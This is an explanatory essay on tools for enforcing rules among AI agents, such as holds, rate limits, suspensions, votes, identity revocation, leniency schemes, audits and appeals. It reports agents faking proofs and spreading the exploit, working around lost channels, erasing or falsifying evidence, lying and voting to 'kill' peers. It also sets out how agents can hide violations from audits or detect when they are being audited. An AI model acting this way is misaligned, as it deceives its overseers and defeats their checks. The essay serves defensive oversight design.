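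None of these experiments directly compares an appointed enforcer with punishment by the agents themselves. The Cournot study tests enforcement against no enforcement, the corruption study compares forms of government, and the hierarchical games let only managers punish. A direct test could use the public goods game from the hierarchical games and give the same ten punishment tokens either to one manager or to the five agents, two each. Everyone would need to see the same contributions, so that the only difference was who could punish. Some runs should also include a manager that takes bribes or punishes honest workers, because the elections so far have given voters little reason to remove anyone.

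## Enforcement tools for agent systems

Whether a central office or the agents themselves enforce the rules, a designer has to decide what the enforcer can do. The table lists the main options, from mildest to most severe.

| Tool | How it works | Evidence it should require | Reversible? | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute a claim | An agent marks an entry as disputed, and a reviewer must respond | A specific fault that someone else can check | Yes | Discrediting a rival with endless objections |
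| Hold or reject a submission | The system keeps the work out of circulation, for a time or for good | For a hold, a credible doubt; for a rejection, a failed check | Yes, apart from the lost time | Delaying a rival until its work is worthless |
| Remove an entry | The system hides the entry but keeps a copy | A failed test or a reviewer's confirmation | Yes, but not what others did in the meantime | Deleting a competitor's results |
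| Limit an agent's rate | The system caps its submissions or messages per hour | A pattern across several actions | Yes | Slowing a competitor during a race |
| Suspend tools or computing power | The operator withdraws permissions or stops the agent's process | Signs of harm in progress, with a full check soon afterwards | Mostly, if the operator saves the agent's memory | Silencing a critic |
| Expel by vote | Members vote, and the system removes the agent | Evidence that every voter can inspect, plus a reply from the accused | Yes, though the agent may return too late to matter | A majority removing its rivals |
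| Revoke an identity | The issuer cancels the credential that other systems accept | Records from outside the accuser's control, and a human decision | Only partly, because other systems may go on blocking the agent | Shutting an honest agent out everywhere |

Enforcement actions should require stronger evidence when the damage they could do is harder to repair. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests a similar progression for collusion, meaning cooperation that the system's rules forbid. A weak suspicion leads to closer scrutiny, a stronger one to limits on communication, and only a well-supported one to a sanction.

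Even a dispute mark, the mildest tool, needs some care. A mark on the first fake proof in the DeepMind library would have warned readers within seconds. To avoid teaching them how the proof was faked, the system could show readers only the mark and send the details to a reviewer. The reviewer also needs a deadline, because otherwise any agent could damage a rival's work without penalty by raising an objection that goes unanswered.

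### What a 15-minute hold would do

Suppose DeepMind's system had kept each accepted proof out of the shared library for 15 minutes instead of publishing it at once.

The timings in this example are invented. Each cheating agent submits one fake every five minutes. One more agent learns the method from each fake that appears in the library, and submits its own first fake five minutes later. Under these assumptions, and without a hold, fakes use up the 34 remaining problems in 25 minutes, close to the 27 minutes of the real run.

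| Minutes after the first fake | Fakes accepted without a hold | Fakes accepted with a 15-minute hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 4 |
| 20 | 31 | 6 |
| 25 | 34 | 9 |
| 45 | 34 | 34 |

If nobody checks anything during the hold, it saves the pool for only 20 more minutes. The hold works much better with a check. At minute 15, just before the first fake would appear, one agent has submitted four fakes, compared with the 15 that eight agents would have submitted without the hold. The organisers could reject the four fakes and reopen four problems before any other agent had learned the method from the library.

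That check would have to be better than the original grader, which, according to Kumari, relied on a list of banned keywords, code matching and a test that the proof compiled in Lean. A hold on the library also would not stop direct messages, through which some of the cheating agents shared the method.

The hold would also delay honest agents. Before the cheating began, the group was solving a problem every 92 seconds, so a 15-minute hold would have hidden about ten of its latest proofs at any moment. An agent that needed one of them would have had to wait or prove the result again. If one in five of the 37 honest proofs had waited the full 15 minutes for a hidden one, the hold would have delayed about seven proofs.

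The designer also has to choose when a problem locks. If it locks on submission, a cheat can still shut honest agents out for 15 minutes at a time. Locking it only after the hold avoids this, but two honest agents may then finish the same problem, and one's work will be wasted. The later lock seems better wherever cheating is a serious risk, since duplicated work does less harm than a stolen problem.

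### Slowing an agent down

A rate limit can work without anyone accusing an agent, because it can apply to every agent from the start. The 100 agents solved 37 problems honestly in 57 minutes, an average of 0.37 each. A cap of one accepted proof per agent every half hour would therefore have affected few agents, though it would have held back any unusually good ones. In the 27 minutes of cheating, the same cap would have limited the 14 cheating agents to 14 fake proofs instead of 34.

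The cap would have left 20 problems open for everyone else without anyone having to decide who was cheating. It fails if one operator can run many agents, since each agent gets its own allowance.

### Suspending tools and computing power

Lewis Hammond, lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, has suggested restricting an offending agent's access to computing power or tools. The MIT Technology Review article on this idea cautions that a majority might unite against an individual, according to the summary in *Agenti umělé inteligence udali své podvádějící kolegy* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026).

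Idowu and colleagues list several ways to suspend an agent partially, such as closing its communication channels, cutting it off from shared memory, or withdrawing particular tools. Taking away only the submission tool would have stopped prover-theta from adding fakes while leaving it able to answer questions. Stopping its process would also have prevented it from defending itself, so designers should reserve that step for harm that a narrower suspension cannot prevent.

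Suspension works less reliably on agents than on ordinary devices. An opinion piece in CyberScoop describes a US defence programme that disconnects any device that fails a security check. Unlike a disconnected laptop, an AI agent may look for a way around the block. OpenAI's agents built new message boards within two days of losing the old one. An effective suspension therefore has to cover every credential the agent holds and any copies of itself it can start.

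Shutting down an agent does not undo what it has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may fail when agents take irreversible actions. For example, if an agent has published a stolen password, shutting it down prevents further actions, but someone still has to change the password.

### A vote among the 100 agents

Suppose DeepMind's agents had voted on expelling prover-theta, with all 24 objectors in favour, all 14 cheats against, and the 62 unaware agents too busy to vote.

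| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 20 of 38 | Passes with 24 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 26 of 38 | Fails by 2 |
| Half the membership | 50 of 100 | Fails by 26 |

Under the last rule, each agent that is too busy to vote has the same effect as a vote for prover-theta. Lowering the threshold creates the opposite danger. If only the votes cast count, 14 cheats can expel prover-beta whenever fewer than 14 objectors vote. This could easily have happened in the first few minutes, before most objectors had noticed anything.

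Barring prover-theta from voting on its own case would make the vote 24 to 13, still just short of two-thirds. Barring all 14 suspects would make the vote unanimous, but agents could then stop their opponents from voting by accusing them.

A small jury avoids some of these problems. The system could draw nine agents at random, pause their other work, and give them a test like prover-rho's to run for themselves. With 14 cheats among 100 agents, cheats would form a majority of the jury only about 0.2 percent of the time. The other jurors would still have to follow the evidence, and agents do not always check what others tell them. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in Emergence AI's second simulation accepted false information without verifying it and voted to "kill" another agent.

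DeepMind's researchers also propose temporary bans, according to Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka. A jury could impose one quickly, and a mistaken ban would do less harm than a mistaken permanent expulsion.

### Copies, new names and new versions

Revoking an identity is the most severe tool, but it works only if the identity is hard to replace. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who, after Model A is sanctioned, releases Model A.1 with 1 percent of the parameters changed. No accepted standard defines when a modified agent counts as a new one.

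Bans are also hard to target when agents are copies of the same model. The DeepMind agents all had the same weights, so banning the model would have removed the 24 objectors and the 62 unaware agents along with the cheats. If only prover-theta had been banned, its operator could have started an identical replacement, which might or might not have cheated.

One way to divide the penalty is to ban the individual agent immediately and make its operator responsible for any replacement. The replacement could start on probation, with a low rate limit and a hold on its submissions. If several copies then broke the same rule, the operator would have to explain or fix the fault before starting more. This arrangement is harder to evade than a ban on an agent's name, but it requires reliable information about who runs each agent.

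### Penalties triggered by proof

Ethereum, a public blockchain, can enforce its rules without a judge. Its participants keep a shared record of transactions, and computers called validators propose and vote on new blocks of that record. Each validator deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the protocol can destroy some or all of that deposit as a penalty, called slashing.

A validator commits a slashable offence if it signs two different blocks for the same time slot, or two votes that contradict each other in certain defined ways. The pair of signed messages is the proof, and any computer on the network can check it without considering the validator's intent. Anyone who finds such a pair can send it to the network, and the validator that proposes the next block can include it. The protocol then applies the penalty automatically.

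The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 reduced the immediate penalty from 1/32 of the validator's stake to 1/4,096, or from 1 ether to about 0.008 for a stake of 32 ether. The reward is also 1/4,096 of the stake, and it goes to the validator that puts the proof in a block, even if someone else found it.

The offender must also leave the validator set and wait about 36 days to withdraw its money. Halfway through the wait, it pays a second penalty. The percentage of its stake that it loses is three times the percentage of all staked ether held by validators slashed at around the same time. A validator with 32 ether loses 3 percent, or 0.96 ether, if the slashed validators hold 1 percent of the total, and loses its whole stake if they hold a third.

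This keeps the penalty small for an isolated accident but makes it ruinous for a coordinated attack. Copying the second penalty for language models would be risky, because a thousand copies of one model may make the same innocent mistake at once and be penalised as if they had conspired.

### Why language models rarely leave such proof

When an agent signs two contradictory statements, the signatures are enough to prove an offence. But a signature on a misleading research summary proves only which agent wrote it, and two honest readers may disagree about whether the summary is misleading.

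Collusion is even harder to police. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with similar training may behave alike without coordinating, and that an agent that has learned to collude may have nothing comparable to knowledge that it is doing so. Even when the harm is obvious, investigators may be unable to trace it to a particular agent, component or training decision. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties under such uncertainty could make agents avoid useful cooperation.

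A human informant can hand over emails or contracts, but an agent may offer only a summary or a probability, which is a reason to treat the agent's report as grounds for investigation rather than as proof.

Designers can make some rules checkable by a program. An agent selling exclusive rights could sign each offer, so that two signed offers of the same rights to different buyers would prove a violation. An agent that claims to have run a test could submit the code and output so that someone can rerun it. Automatic penalties suit rules like these. When a rule needs interpretation, the system should apply a reversible hold until a reviewer decides.

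### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first agent to hand over its logs gets the largest benefit and those that follow get smaller ones.

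Suppose two agents each gain 10 a round by colluding and face a 20 percent chance of a fine of 30. The expected fine is 6, so collusion earns each of them 4 on average. Now suppose the system offers immunity to whichever agent confesses first. If one stays silent and its partner confesses, the silent agent pays the fine and loses 20 overall. An agent that puts the chance of its partner confessing above one in six therefore expects to lose by staying silent.

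The offer is weaker between agents that trust each other. An agent that confesses keeps its 10 this round but loses the 4 it would have made in each later round. With two or more rounds left, two agents that trust each other do better by staying silent. Colluders may also punish an agent that confesses, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the benefits. Limiting each agent to one grant of immunity would make taking turns less profitable, provided an agent could not return under another name.

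Leniency could help with agents like prover-zeta and prover-iota, which used the DeepMind exploit but also proposed repairs. The organisers could have let them keep credit for their honest proofs in return for details of the exploit. Leniency would not help with an agent that does not recognise its own behaviour as a violation.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest "shadow agents", which watch for collusion without competing for the main reward. They would gain nothing by removing a rival, but an agent rewarded only for detecting collusion has a reason to over-report it.

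### Records that agents cannot erase

All these tools depend on evidence, which an agent may be able to destroy or falsify, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study this problem in an October 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* According to Market Business News, their model predicts that more frequent audits will deter some violations but lead the remaining violators to hide their actions more thoroughly.

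Suppose an agent faces a penalty of 200 if an audit exposes its violation, but can spend 3 to halve the chance that an audit finds anything.

| Audit rate | Expected cost of violating openly | Expected cost of violating and hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 4% | 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

An agent that gains 5 from the violation commits it at the lower audit rate but not at the higher one. An agent that gains 15 commits it at both rates, but starts hiding it at the higher one. Audits catch 2 percent of the second agent's violations at either rate, so an operator watching that figure would see no benefit from doubling the audits. A fall in the figure also would not mean there were fewer violations.

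Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance which actions the auditor will inspect, and the penalty is large enough. If an agent can easily erase all the evidence, raising the penalty does not guarantee detection. These results are theoretical, and Gans and Holden did not test the proposed controls in a working company network.

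The first condition rules out relying on an agent's own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the log lists three emails, but an independent gateway for outgoing messages shows four. An auditor who read only the log would reach the same verdict whether or not the agent had sent the fourth email.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes tamper-evident logs anchored to a blockchain. These logs still need copies on another machine, because anyone who takes over the original machine could delete the latest entries.

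The second condition is also hard to meet. In the agent software that *Blindfold* (2026) examines, agents could freely find out whether they had been selected for an audit, and an agent that knew what to look for invalidated the audit's results. Making a separate random draw for each tool call, instead of one for the whole task, solved the problem.

Gans and Holden also consider an agent that cannot complete its task. If it earns credit only for completion, it may have little to lose by trying something forbidden. Giving it credit for recognising that it should stop gives it a reason not to try. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position before the Hugging Face attack, since many of their tasks were impossible. Credit for reporting an impossible task might have removed the motive for the attack more easily than any sanction, although agents could then report difficult tasks as impossible.

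### Who can act when agents belong to different companies

A company can suspend its own agents, but often it can only block someone else's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers on this basis.

| Tier | Who governs | Tools likely to be available |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | All seven |
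| Federated | Several organisations share a platform and agreed rules | The platform can hold work, limit rates or expel; each owner controls its agents' computing power |
| Open | No central authority | Each party can block an agent and complain to its operator |

The last column applies their tiers to the tools discussed here. They conclude that controls move further out of an organisation's reach at each tier, towards shared frameworks and public infrastructure. The July attack fits this pattern because Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could stop them running.

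Reid and colleagues note that even when every agent keeps a readable log, the reasoning behind a joint decision may be spread across several agents, so that no single log contains all of it. Companies that share a platform should therefore agree in advance which records each must keep and who may demand them, because an organisation accused of misconduct has little reason to volunteer its logs.

### Appeals and expiry

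An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. The accused agent must be able to see the evidence and reply. If the suspension has stopped its process, its operator could reply instead, or the system could automatically send every suspension for review. A suspension should end if nobody reviews it by the deadline, unless a person decides that the risk is too great. Otherwise an enforcer could ban an agent permanently by ignoring its appeal.

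Idowu and colleagues add that whoever tunes agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for sanctions. A team under pressure to deliver results might overlook violations by its best agent.

Human institutions often fix the length of a ban in advance. The World Bank barred one construction company from its projects for two years and another for four and a half. A fixed ban alone may achieve little with an AI agent, which will behave the same way afterwards if nobody has changed it. It might be better to readmit the agent once its operator has found and repaired the fault, and then keep it on probation for a period. Bans should also have a maximum length, so that an operator who cannot prove a repair is not shut out forever over a minor offence.

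### Human review of irreversible steps

People cannot review every decision in a large system. Suppose agents interact a million times a day and a monitor flags one interaction in a thousand. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 flags would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. If only 20 of the flags could lead to an irreversible action, such as revoking an identity or deleting an agent's memory, one person could review those in about three hours and 20 minutes. Software could apply holds and short suspensions in the other cases.

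That division still costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* observes that human oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their autonomy. The division also depends on the software correctly recognising which steps are irreversible. For example, a short hold on a time-critical order may do permanent damage even though the system can lift the hold at any moment.

### Who answers for a wrongful ban

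*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. A company whose agent files a false report would then be liable for the damage. But if the report leads to a wrongful ban, the platform that accepted it is also involved, and perhaps another company whose model checked it.

When a platform acts on a mistaken report, it seems fairest for the platform to pay first, because it made the decision and held the evidence. It could then recover the cost from the reporter's operator if the operator's agent had lied or had kept filing false reports after a warning. Making operators pay for every mistake would probably lead careful companies to tell their agents not to report anything, while if nobody had to pay, the platform would have little reason to check reports before acting on them.

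To put things right, the platform would need to lift the ban, restore the agent's credit and reputation score, tell any other systems that had copied the ban, and compensate the operator for lost work. In a contest like DeepMind's, it might also have to reopen problems that other agents had solved in the meantime, which would disadvantage agents that had done nothing wrong.

All of this requires knowing who is behind each agent. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* reports that only 28 percent of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. If nobody can make that connection, the operator of a wrongly banned agent may have only the platform to claim against.
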